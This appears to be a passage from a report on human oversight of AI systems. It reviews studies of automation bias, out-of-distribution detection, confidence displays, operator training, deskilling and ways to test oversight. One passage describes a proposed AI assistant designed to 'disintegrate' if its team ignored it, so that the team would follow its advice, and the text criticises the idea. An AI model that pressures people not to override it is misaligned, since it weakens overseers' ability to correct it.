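Suppose 0.5% of outputs were wrong in testing. With these losses, the operator should accept outputs inside the validated domain without checking them. Outside that domain, the probability of error might still be 0.5%, or it might be 40%. The test results are consistent with both, because no tests were run under those conditions.

An operator who has learned how much weight to give the model on familiar cases also can't assume that the same weight suits a new kind of case. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of this on forecasting questions. The researchers fitted a formula that weighted human and AI forecasts, then applied it to a topic they had left out. Accuracy fell little or not at all on some topics, and on one group of price questions the formula did better than one fitted to that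 topic. But the relation between human and AI forecasts sometimes shifted a lot from topic to topic, in ways the researchers found hard to anticipate.

The operator in the worked example doesn't need a precise probability, because checking is the better choice anywhere between 0.6% and 48%. Checking when the true probability is 0.1% wastes only about 4, while accepting when it is 30% wastes 235. An operator who considers 0.5% and 30% equally likely should use the average, about 15%, and check.

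Checks also help operators estimate the error rate under the new conditions. Suppose an operator checks ten outputs and finds five errors. Since the check catches only 80% of errors, the estimated error rate is 5 ÷ (10 × 0.8), or 62.5%, which is above the threshold for stopping. With only ten cases, the 95% range is wide, from roughly 23% to 100%, but it excludes the tested rate of 0.5%. The estimate assumes that the check still catches 80% of errors under the new conditions.

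### Whether people notice departures

All of this assumes that the operator suspects the model is outside its domain. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested how people respond to AI predictions on cases unlike those the AI was trained on. They ran three tasks with 1,296 paid online workers in each. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

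The researchers trained each model on part of the data and kept another part as unfamiliar cases. They trained the recidivism models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were outside the training distribution. They trained the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases under one of six conditions, which differed in how much AI help participants received. The figures below are for participants who had no AI help and for the models on the same cases.

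| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the recidivism tasks, people agreed with the AI about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Overtrust, meaning agreement with wrong predictions, was also lower on those cases, significantly so under all six conditions in the pretrial task and under three in the reoffending task. In profession detection, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases, usually by no more than two points, and overtrust mostly didn't change.

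These results don't establish that people sensed the departure in the recidivism tasks and missed it in the other task. Three of the six conditions hid the AI's predictions during the test. In the pretrial task, even participants who never saw any AI output made judgements that matched its wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases, and they couldn't have noticed a problem with those predictions. In the reoffending task, overtrust fell significantly in only one of the three conditions that displayed predictions.

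The profession result has a similar problem. People working alone were more accurate on the short, unfamiliar biographies than on the long ones, so they would agree with more of the AI's correct predictions even if their trust in it stayed the same. Agreement changed outside the training distribution in this experiment, but that is weak evidence about whether people notice when an input falls outside it.

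In one study, no group with AI help significantly outperformed the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, even in the recidivism tasks, where the AI was barely better than a coin toss. If participants noticed that a case was unfamiliar, that wasn't enough for them to do significantly better than the AI. Liu and colleagues chose the split between familiar and unfamiliar cases to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible, so a subtler departure could be harder to notice. Their participants were not judges or other specialists.

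According to Lai, Carton and colleagues in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021) that people relied on the model more outside its training distribution, where it performed worse.

Part of the conflict may come from treating agreement as reliance, since a person can reach the same answer as the model without relying on it. A cleaner measure is how often people change their initial answer after seeing the model's output.

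Self-doubt is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI because short biographies left them unsure. Self-doubt could also explain Chiang and Yin's result if unfamiliar cases felt harder, but it explains the results of the other tasks poorly. In a pilot study with 15 students, participants felt less confident about pretrial violations than about professions, yet agreement with the AI on unfamiliar cases fell in the pretrial task. People were also more accurate on short biographies, so there is little sign that those cases were harder.

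A third explanation concerns feedback. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who don't learn whether a model was right judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Reliance should then fall if the model leaves its domain and starts to contradict people on those cases. If its new errors occur where people have no firm opinion, reliance could stay the same or rise. This could explain both results, but because it allows for either, neither tests it. To test it, researchers would have to record people's confidence on each case before showing them the output.

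Until such tests exist, a deployer shouldn't assume that operators will notice a departure from the outputs alone.

### Learning where a model fails

An operator who doesn't notice that a model has left its domain might still learn which cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the dividing line between a model's correct and incorrect outputs its error boundary. They used an imaginary production line to test how well people learn this boundary. For each object, participants either accepted the AI's recommendation or did the work themselves, and then saw the result.

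People did better when the boundary between the model's correct and incorrect outputs was simple and consistent. A rule such as "it fails on red squares" is easier to learn than one that combines several features, and easier to use if the model fails on nearly all red squares than if it fails on only some. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee.

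To learn where a model becomes unreliable, an operator needs feedback on the kinds of cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model fails on 30% of scans that show a metal implant and on 2% of the others. After 20 implant scans, a radiologist would have seen six failures on average, enough to become suspicious. But if only one scan in 200 shows an implant, seeing 20 of them takes about 4,000 scans, and the radiologist must find out the true diagnosis each time. Moving outside the validated domain can also change where the model is reliable, so an operator may confidently accept outputs for cases the model used to handle well.

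Operators can instead decide before deployment which cases the model may act on. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for moderating comments, and the model could act only on comments that contained one of the chosen words. When the model had learned from the same kind of comments, this combination was more precise than the model or the rules alone. When the model had learned from different data, adding the rules still improved it, but the combination did worse than the rules alone. Limiting a poor model to the cases it handles better may therefore be less effective than switching it off.

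### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Experienced operators often feel that an output is wrong before they can say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when such feelings are reliable. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled firefighters. Although they came from these opposing traditions, they agreed that intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for its cues to predict what happens, and the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. They also warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

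Predicting reoffending meets these conditions poorly. The cues are weak, the outcome can take two years to appear, and nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have broken the terms of release. A strong feeling that the AI is wrong about a defendant is therefore little reason to override it.

An operator's intuition may still be useful when the model is outside its domain, because conditions that are new to the model may be familiar to the operator. A grid engineer who has worked through 20 ice storms may judge the next one well even if the model's data include none, so the engineer's view should be given considerable weight. But after thousands of households install heat pumps, the engineer's sense of a normal winter evening may be as outdated as the model's data. The engineer then needs fresh measurements, and should restrict or stop the system if they aren't available.

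### Automation bias in experts

Wang and colleagues (2023) found in the knee MRI study that Bauer cites that expertise doesn't protect people from following a wrong output. Each clinician in this crossover study worked both with and without the tool, which makes it possible to separate errors the tool prevented from errors it caused.

The balance between the two depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose clinicians are right on 88% of scans without help. When they would have been wrong, a correct output puts them right 75% of the time. When they would have been right, a wrong output misleads them 40% of the time. If the tool's errors are independent of theirs, then:

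| Tool's accuracy | Errors prevented per 100 scans | Errors caused per 100 scans | Clinicians' accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8.7 | 1.1 | 95.7% |
| 70% | 6.3 | 10.6 | 83.7% |

These clinicians behave the same way in both rows, but the tool helps them inside its domain, while outside it they would do better alone. They break even when the tool is about 80% accurate. A hospital that measures automation bias only on familiar scans could therefore find it tolerable and underestimate the harm it causes when the tool is outside its domain.

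There isn't enough expert evidence to put reliable numbers into this calculation for most jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, lists automation bias as a risk but notes that orthopaedic studies don't always measure it directly. It also warns that false positives and false negatives may do more harm with uncommon conditions, poor images, anatomy altered by surgery and patients who are scarce in the training data. A model is most likely to be outside its validated domain in these cases.

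### Confidence displays

Confidence figures are supposed to help operators see which outputs need their attention. Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025). Their 130 online participants supervised a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each round lasted 18 seconds and showed 15 pictures, five of them wrongly labelled. All five errors had a yellow border, which meant confidence below 80%.

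All participants had learned beforehand that the model handled only cats and dogs. Half saw errors in which the model had confused the two, while the other half saw errors on animals it couldn't classify at all, such as squirrels. The second group said they understood better how the model worked, and they corrected errors faster, but they corrected fewer of them. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

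A better sense of how a model works therefore didn't lead to better corrections, even when a border marked every error. The result may not apply to experts with more time, and the two groups saw different pictures as well as different types of error. Harris and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people performed better with a model that reported well-calibrated confidence than with one that was always confident. A confidence display can help, but much of the benefit depends on calibration.

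When a model is operating outside its validated domain, its calibration is unknown. A displayed confidence of 99.5% implies an error probability of 0.5%, so an operator using the loss calculation would accept the output without a check. If outputs with that score are wrong 20% of the time, the operator would decide better with no display. A deployer could replace the figure with "not tested under these conditions" whenever a monitor detects that the model has left its domain.

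Stating overall accuracy more clearly doesn't solve this either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy figure. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but understanding it better didn't necessarily improve how people relied on the system or how well they performed with it.

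### Explanations

Explanations might help an operator catch a wrong output by exposing faults in the reasons for it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that results across many fields are mixed. In some experiments, explanations did harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

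Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. Participants in the recidivism tasks found these more useful than a fixed display, but the interactive explanations didn't improve their accuracy or reduce overtrust, inside or outside the training distribution. Participants took 12 minutes with the interactive versions and 7 with the others. Those who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age, race or sex, depending on the task, among the features that had most influenced them. They were less likely to name some of the features that best predicted the outcome in the pretrial data.

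These experiments used simple models and mostly lay participants, so they don't rule out benefits for specialists. An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something the operator can verify. A radiologist who reads "High risk because of an opacity in the left lung" can check that part of the scan, but an operator given a list of weights for seven features has nothing to check. Even a verifiable explanation describes how the model reached its answer and can leave out whatever has changed since training, as it would in the targeting example.

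### Models that abstain

A model that declines to answer some questions removes those cases from the operator's workload, or at least marks them for a full human decision. The operator must still decide what to do with the answers it does give. Suppose a model would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and it abstains on 60 of those and on 20 that it would have got right. The remaining 920 answers include 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.3%. That is still about seven times the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile in the worked example.

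Checking a model's answers can still be worthwhile when it declines the hardest cases. If a model declines 80 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of the other 920 wrong, those errors would cost 40,000 without checks. With checks, the expected loss would be 12,600: 4,600 for the checks and 8,000 for the eight errors they miss. Someone must also decide the 80 declined cases, and their number can rise sharply after the system leaves its validated domain.

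## Training operators and keeping their skills

Few people start an oversight job with all the knowledge and skills it requires. A grid engineer may know the network well but not what a forecast's confidence figure means, while a data scientist may understand the figure but not know that a large factory closed last week. An organisation has to find out what its operators lack, choose training that helps, and keep their skills from fading once the AI system does most of the work.

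### Four kinds of competence

Stadelmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the job. System literacy, a large part of functional awareness, is knowing what the model's confidence does and doesn't mean. Procedural expertise is being able to run checks and escalate problems under time pressure. Operators also need behavioural awareness.

All four matter when a forecast gives 620 megawatts for an evening on which the engineer expected 900. The engineer needs domain expertise to arrive at 900, and functional awareness to know that on an unusually cold evening the forecast may be wrong even if its confidence score is high. Engineers with behavioural awareness know that at the end of a night shift they tend to accept whatever is on the screen. Procedural expertise lets them run a separate calculation and reach a supervisor before the decision is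 due.

If catching an error requires all four competences, training only one has a limited effect. An operator who gets each part right 80% of the time, independently of the others, catches 0.8^4, or 41%, of errors. Raising one part to 95% increases this to 49%, while raising all four to 90% increases it to 66%. Real competences overlap, so these numbers are only illustrative. Stadelmann and colleagues say that the size of each contribution is unknown, and they want researchers to test which combinations of expertise lead people to challenge AI outputs reliably.

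Experts in a task don't automatically know when to accept advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label, tutors answered wrongly on 20.6% of the questions where the AI was right, compared with 13.4% for online workers. Tutors also did worse in two conditions that highlighted parts of the text. The groups didn't differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the gap probably came from how the tutors treated the advice. An organisation that recruits experts to oversee a system may therefore need to train them to avoid undertrust as well as overtrust.

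### Lessons about machine learning

The most direct way to teach functional awareness is to explain that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data. *You'd Better Stop!* found that people relied on a model more outside its training distribution, and that a brief lesson of this kind reduced their overtrust on those cases, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). In a later study of laypeople, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022), tutorials helped participants who were good at the task to reduce their overtrust, but didn't change how much weaker participants relied on the model.

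The weaker participants may have had good reason to keep following the model. Someone who gets 50% of cases right alone does better to follow a model even after learning that its accuracy has dropped to 60%, whereas someone who gets 75% right gains by distrusting it. Functional awareness therefore seems to help most when the operator could do the task without the system.

These experiments give some support to the claim that operators need to understand how models behave outside their domain. But the participants had just heard a warning about unfamiliar data when they encountered it. The results may not hold for an operator who took the same lesson eight months ago and has since seen thousands of correct outputs.

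### Feedback on people's own mistakes

He and colleagues tried to help people judge their own performance more accurately. Their 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. About half then took a four-question tutorial that showed the right answer after each attempt and explained any mistakes. Everyone finished by answering six more questions.

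In the first round, people who overrated their own performance were only 45% accurate. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of initial disagreements, compared with about half for everyone else. The researchers hoped the tutorial would make them more willing to take good advice. The table shows the results for participants who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score.

| Measure | Underrated themselves: before | After | Overrated themselves: before | After |
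|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The 50 people who had overrated themselves improved on all three measures, though none of the gains met the strict significance threshold the researchers used because they were testing several hypotheses. The 37 who had underrated themselves did significantly worse on all three. He and colleagues suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought and then trusted themselves too much, or that seeing the AI make a mistake in the tutorial made them less willing to rely on it.

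Luck could produce much the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, and everyone guesses they got four of the six right. Those who happen to score five or six will count as underrating themselves, and their average score will be 86%. Those who score three or less will count as overrating themselves, and their average will be 41%. In the next round, both groups will average 57%, even without a tutorial. Luck could also explain the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

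A fairer test would compare people who overrated themselves and took the tutorial with similar people who didn't. Across all participants, the researchers found no significant difference in final performance between those who took the tutorial and those who didn't. He and colleagues think that opposite effects on the two groups may have cancelled out, but the tutorial may also have done very little. They advise showing learners the strengths and weaknesses of both themselves and the system. That is sensible, since a trainer who only tells people they are worse than they think could harm those who already doubt themselves, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

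### Debugging exercises

People might learn more about a model by looking for its faults. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was right on eight of every ten reviews, and it highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each answer. Between two rounds of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants debugged eight of the model's outputs. They corrected misleading highlights, judged whether the advice was right and received feedback on both. The others classified the eight extra reviews without feedback.

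Among those who debugged, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They underestimated the model from the start, guessing it was right on about six reviews in ten, and the exercise didn't correct that.

The researchers suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. The choice of examples may have contributed, because the model was wrong on four of the eight debugging examples but on only two of the ten reviews in each round. Anyone who took the exercise as a fair sample would have expected far too many errors. Under the losses used earlier to compare accepting, checking and stopping, an operator who expected a 50% error rate would stop the system, even though checking leads to a smaller loss at a rate of 20%. However, changes in reliance didn't differ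 significantly between the groups that debugged and the group that didn't, so some of the fall in accuracy may have had another cause, such as fatigue in a session that lasted 51 minutes on average.

The number of failures people see affects how much they use a system, even without instruction. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 577 participants used a generative system that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts to draw diagrams. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easier diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones, although failure on an easy task might seem a worse sign. A training session full of failures could therefore make operators use the system less in general without teaching them which outputs to doubt.

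### Teaching where the model is weak

A more targeted approach teaches operators which kinds of case the model gets wrong. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022), online workers practised on selected questions and tried to apply what they learned to similar ones. Their performance improved when they drew the right lessons, but not everyone did.

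In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried stating the lesson as a rule. A program groups the cases the model handles badly, and a language model describes each group, for example as "linear equations in one variable". Users learn the descriptions and practise with them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, report that this improved people's accuracy when they classified images with the help of a vision model, but didn't help people who answered exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model.

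Stringham and colleagues set out to explain the second result. They measure whether a pattern is worth teaching with two quantities:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / right outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions involve unit conversion, and the model gets 30 of those wrong. The pattern "unit conversion" has a coverage of 30%, because it includes 30 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 1, because it includes as many wrong answers as right ones. A very broad pattern such as "hard problems" could cover nearly all the errors but would include so many correct answers that a warning based on it would be useless.

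The researchers searched 4,900 school mathematics problems for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A user who learned that one pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 88.8%. Automatic methods also had trouble finding the known patterns. One method that asked a language model to describe the errors came close, but the clustering method from 2023 did not, so the users in that experiment may have learned inaccurate rules.

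How success is measured also matters. In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching the patterns helped people anticipate when the model would fail, but didn't improve the joint accuracy of person and model. Suppose an operator recognises all 60 unit-conversion questions and answers them alone, but gets only half of them right. If the model also got half right, joint accuracy stays the same. The researchers recommend measuring anticipation directly, which is a good way to test whether a lesson worked. But a deployer still needs an operator or a fallback that can handle the cases the operator learns to take over from the model.

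These patterns come from cases already tested, so they may not hold outside the validated domain. The error boundaries that operators learn on the job may not hold there either.

### Practice with failures, and with surprise

Research on older kinds of automation is more encouraging. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant plant data before accepting a diagnosis than those who had only been told that the aid could fail. The researchers concluded that such exposure reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

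This seems to conflict with the debugging study, where people also saw a system fail in training. The reason may be that the plant operators could look up the readings behind each diagnosis and did so when in doubt, while the people judging hotel reviews had no separate evidence and could fall back only on their own weak judgement. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, but a trainer can reasonably pair every failure in an exercise with a check that would have revealed it.

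People who have practised handling a failure may not recognise it in a different setting. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly rehearse. Nearly all of them responded correctly when an emergency came in the way they knew from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Their training had seldom required them to work out which emergency they were facing.

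In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had two small groups of pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator. One group knew what was coming, while the other met the problems in an unpredictable and more varied order. The second group then coped better with a problem that neither group expected.

Together, these studies suggest that practice on known failures transfers partly to new ones, and that variety and surprise in training help. They don't show that such practice transfers to every kind of departure from the validated domain. A failing aircraft usually shakes, tilts or sets off a warning, so even a surprised pilot knows something is wrong, whereas a demand forecast that is 20% too low looks like any other forecast.

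A trainer can prepare operators for unfamiliar failures by varying the cause between exercises while keeping the correct response the same. The cause might be a frozen sensor, a factory closure, or a temperature entered in the wrong unit, but each time the operator has to compare the forecast with a separate calculation. Operators who make a habit of this comparison have some chance of catching a failure with a new cause, which they would miss if they had learned only to look for frozen sensors.

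### Co-learning laboratories

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate co-learning, the repeated joint practice of operators and AI systems, with the rescue team that has to identify a missing soldier. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. An organisation stages realistic missions, with the AI system as part of the team's equipment.
2. The team carries out several missions, including some in which the system performs badly or conditions are uncertain.
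3. Cameras, radio recordings and tracking systems capture what the team saw and did.
4. The team leader learns when the system's recommendations are reliable, and which cues in the surroundings suggest that it has missed something.
5. Engineers use the recordings to fine-tune the model, so that it gives this leader the information that best complements her own judgement.
6. The organisation revises displays, escalation procedures and limits on use, keeps the evidence for later audits, and repeats the exercise.

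Joint practice is meant to keep operators involved as well as inform them, because people who lack a meaningful role become bored and start approving outputs mechanically.

An organisation could take most of these steps today, because they amount to good simulator training with careful records. The fifth step is still largely a proposal. Nearly all deployed models stop learning once their developers release them, and Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used generative system that learns continually. They call their military version speculative and list unsolved problems, including models that forget old skills as they learn new ones and the lack of a method for measuring how well a person and a system are learning together.

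The co-learning concept comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on human-AI collaboration in running critical networks such as power grids. Stadelmann and colleagues cite the project's work on co-learning but report no trial in which it helped operators catch more errors. The case for co-learning therefore rests on argument and on the separate evidence for simulator practice.

Tailoring a model to one person also has risks. Fine-tuning produces a new version, and the earlier test results may not hold for it. A model that learns from an operator's feedback may also learn the operator's mistakes, which makes its second opinion less independent. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that might disintegrate if its team ignored it too often, so that the team would be more likely to follow its ethical advice. That would penalise people for overriding the system, which overseers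 sometimes have to do.

Stadelmann and colleagues also warn that training could make operators overconfident or teach them rules of thumb that fail in new conditions. After a dozen exercises, for example, a team might conclude that the system fails only at dusk and then trust it at noon in a snowstorm. They call for experiments that measure whether training improves people's calibration, their detection of departures and their decisions to override under stress. Until someone runs those experiments, operators' feeling more capable after a course does not show that the course worked.

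### Losing the skill to work without the system

Operators can also lose the skills they gained in training, and regular use of an AI system may speed this up. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas in late 2021. After that, the doctors did some examinations with AI and some without.

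The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the difference is real, doctors working unaided would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

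The result is worrying because these doctors were experienced, but it doesn't prove that they lost skill. The study was observational and had no centres without AI for comparison over the same months. It adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records don't show. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

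Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but changed their habits. Doctors used to a program that marks suspicious spots may search less actively when the marks are missing. This habit might disappear after a few days without the system, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by following doctors for some weeks after the AI was switched off. They could test the other explanations by introducing the system at randomly chosen centres first.

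Either explanation is a problem for oversight, because operators who have to take over have no time to get back into practice. If they now perform worse without the AI, they are a weaker fallback than when the organisation approved the arrangement.

Some skills may fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Practice without AI should therefore include the judgements that the system normally makes. For example, grid engineers should practise forecasting demand as well as opening and closing switches by hand.

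### An outline of a programme

None of these studies tests a complete training programme for overseeing AI. A deployer can still put together a reasonable one from the parts with the best support, and change it as results come in. For a grid control room, it might look like this:

| Stage | What operators do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| First qualification | Forecast demand unaided, then learn the domain record and practise checks on known failures | Learning a list of failures instead of a habit of checking |
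| Surprise scenarios | Meet unannounced failures with varied causes, some of them under time pressure | Expecting a failure in every exercise |
| Practice without AI | Make complete forecasts and switching plans by hand | Worse decisions if the practice affects the live network |
| Refreshers | Repeat all three with new cases | Sessions that become predictable |

The first stage begins with unaided work because an operator who can't do the task gains little from knowing that the model is unreliable. Unaided work also gives the organisation a baseline for measuring later skill loss. The lessons on machine learning that follow can be short. Operators need to know that a model produces high-confidence outputs even where it has no data, and under which conditions its confidence was measured.

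Trainers have to decide how many failures to include. If the model fails once in 200 outputs, a realistic session of 40 outputs has only an 18% chance of containing a failure, which is too low for operators to learn from. But a session in which half the outputs are wrong may teach operators to trust the model too little. One solution is to include many failures while operators learn to recognise them, and to tell operators that the rate is artificial. Training then finishes with longer sessions at a rate closer to the real one. Some of these should contain no failures, so that operators also practise leaving correct outputs alone.

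Behavioural awareness is easier to teach from an operator's own record than from a lecture on bias. Suppose an operator checks nine out of ten doubtful forecasts in a quiet session, but only five out of ten when the phone keeps ringing. Comparing the two figures gives the operator a specific reason to ask for help on a busy night. The organisation may also learn that the real problem is workload, which training will not solve.

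Practicing without AI on real cases can lead to errors that the tool would have prevented. In the earlier example of clinicians who read scans, accuracy on familiar scans was 88% without the tool and 95.7% with it. If a hospital has them read one scan in ten unaided, it can expect about 0.8 extra errors per 100 scans. Practicing on archived scans with known diagnoses avoids those errors and gives clinicians immediate feedback. Alternatively, clinicians can record their own reading of each live scan before they see the tool's output, so they practice regularly and can still use the tool to catch their mistakes.

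The experiments on AI advice offer little guidance on how often to hold refresher sessions. In both studies by He and colleagues, participants took less than an hour on average, so the results can't show how long a lesson lasts. An organisation could start with a session every six months and shorten the interval if operators' unaided performance drops between sessions. Operators should also have a session after a long absence, before a season that brings unusual conditions, and when a new model version behaves differently from the one they know.

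## Testing whether the oversight works

Operators who do well in training exercises may still fail to prevent harm on the job. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing harm, and the EU's data protection supervisor similarly asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). A test should therefore start with a list of harms, such as a scan showing a brain bleed going unread for over an hour, and then compare how much harm occurs with and without oversight.

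The severity of the errors operators catch can matter more than the number. Suppose a system makes 40 errors, of which 36 are minor and do 1 unit of harm each, and 4 are serious and do 100 units each, for a total of 436. Operators who catch 28 minor errors reduce the harm by 6%. Operators who catch 24 minor errors and all 4 serious ones also catch 28, but they reduce the harm by 97%.

### Why paperwork and trust scores are weak substitutes

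Harm is hard to measure, so organisations often rely on records that are easier to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments as ways of checking compliance with the EU AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can check all of these from documents without finding out whether the overseer catches errors.

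Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. An auditor can count the signatures, but someone has to test the reviewers with false matches to learn whether the second person ever corrects the first.

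Override rates are also hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 200 outputs are wrong and operators override 44. They may have caught all 40 errors and rejected four correct outputs, or caught no errors and rejected 44 correct outputs. Overriding 44 outputs at random would catch about nine errors. A very low override rate could come from an excellent system or from operators who approve everything.

Reported trust and understanding don't reliably indicate performance, as in the experiment by Harris and colleagues. Reviews of research have a related problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts favourable results in 121 of 140 reports, but the outcomes include user acceptance and efficiency, and relatively few reports measured effects on patients.

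Experiments take more resources than checklists. Langer and colleagues note that experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For a high-risk system, a checklist seems better suited to deciding whether an experiment is worth running. For example, if a checklist shows that the system has no stop button, there is no need to test whether operators would use one in time.

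### Designing a test

Testers need cases that the operators haven't seen, including in training. Some should come from inside the validated domain and some from outside it, and the operators shouldn't know which are which. The outside cases should match the rows of the domain record where the deployer relies on a person to notice that a case is outside the domain.

Most outputs are normally correct, so testers insert seeded failures, which are outputs they know are wrong or departures from the validated domain. The system's own mistakes work best, because an invented error, such as a forecast with two digits swapped, may be much easier to spot than the errors the model really makes. To collect real mistakes, testers can run the system on archived scans from another hospital, or on demand data from an unusual winter, and keep the outputs that turned out to be wrong.

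For AI agents, testers also need to seed failures in the intermediate steps. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, gives the example of an agent that ranks possible sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the study's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrolment figures, but the hand-off leaves out each site's current capacity. The final ranking looks plausible but is misleading. A reviewer who reads only the ranking can't catch this, so the test should record whether reviewers look at the steps behind it.

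Burugupalli and colleagues also treat human review as a control that a company must validate as part of the workflow. Assessors first rate the agent's risk without any controls, so adding a reviewer can't lower that initial rating.

Operators should take the test with their usual queue, interruptions and shift length. A test that gave the overloaded radiologist in the earlier example unlimited time would not measure their performance under real working conditions.

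Testers compare the AI system alone, the person alone and the two together to find out what the combination adds. Operators might remember a case they have already judged, so half of them can judge it with the system's output and the other half without. Seeding the test with extra wrong outputs distorts the comparison. If testers raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 20%, the system alone scores 80% in the test but would score 99% in service. They have to recalculate the scores for the error rate they expect in use. Nobody knows that rate outside the validated domain, so they should repeat the calculation there for several plausible rates.

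### Separating sensitivity from caution
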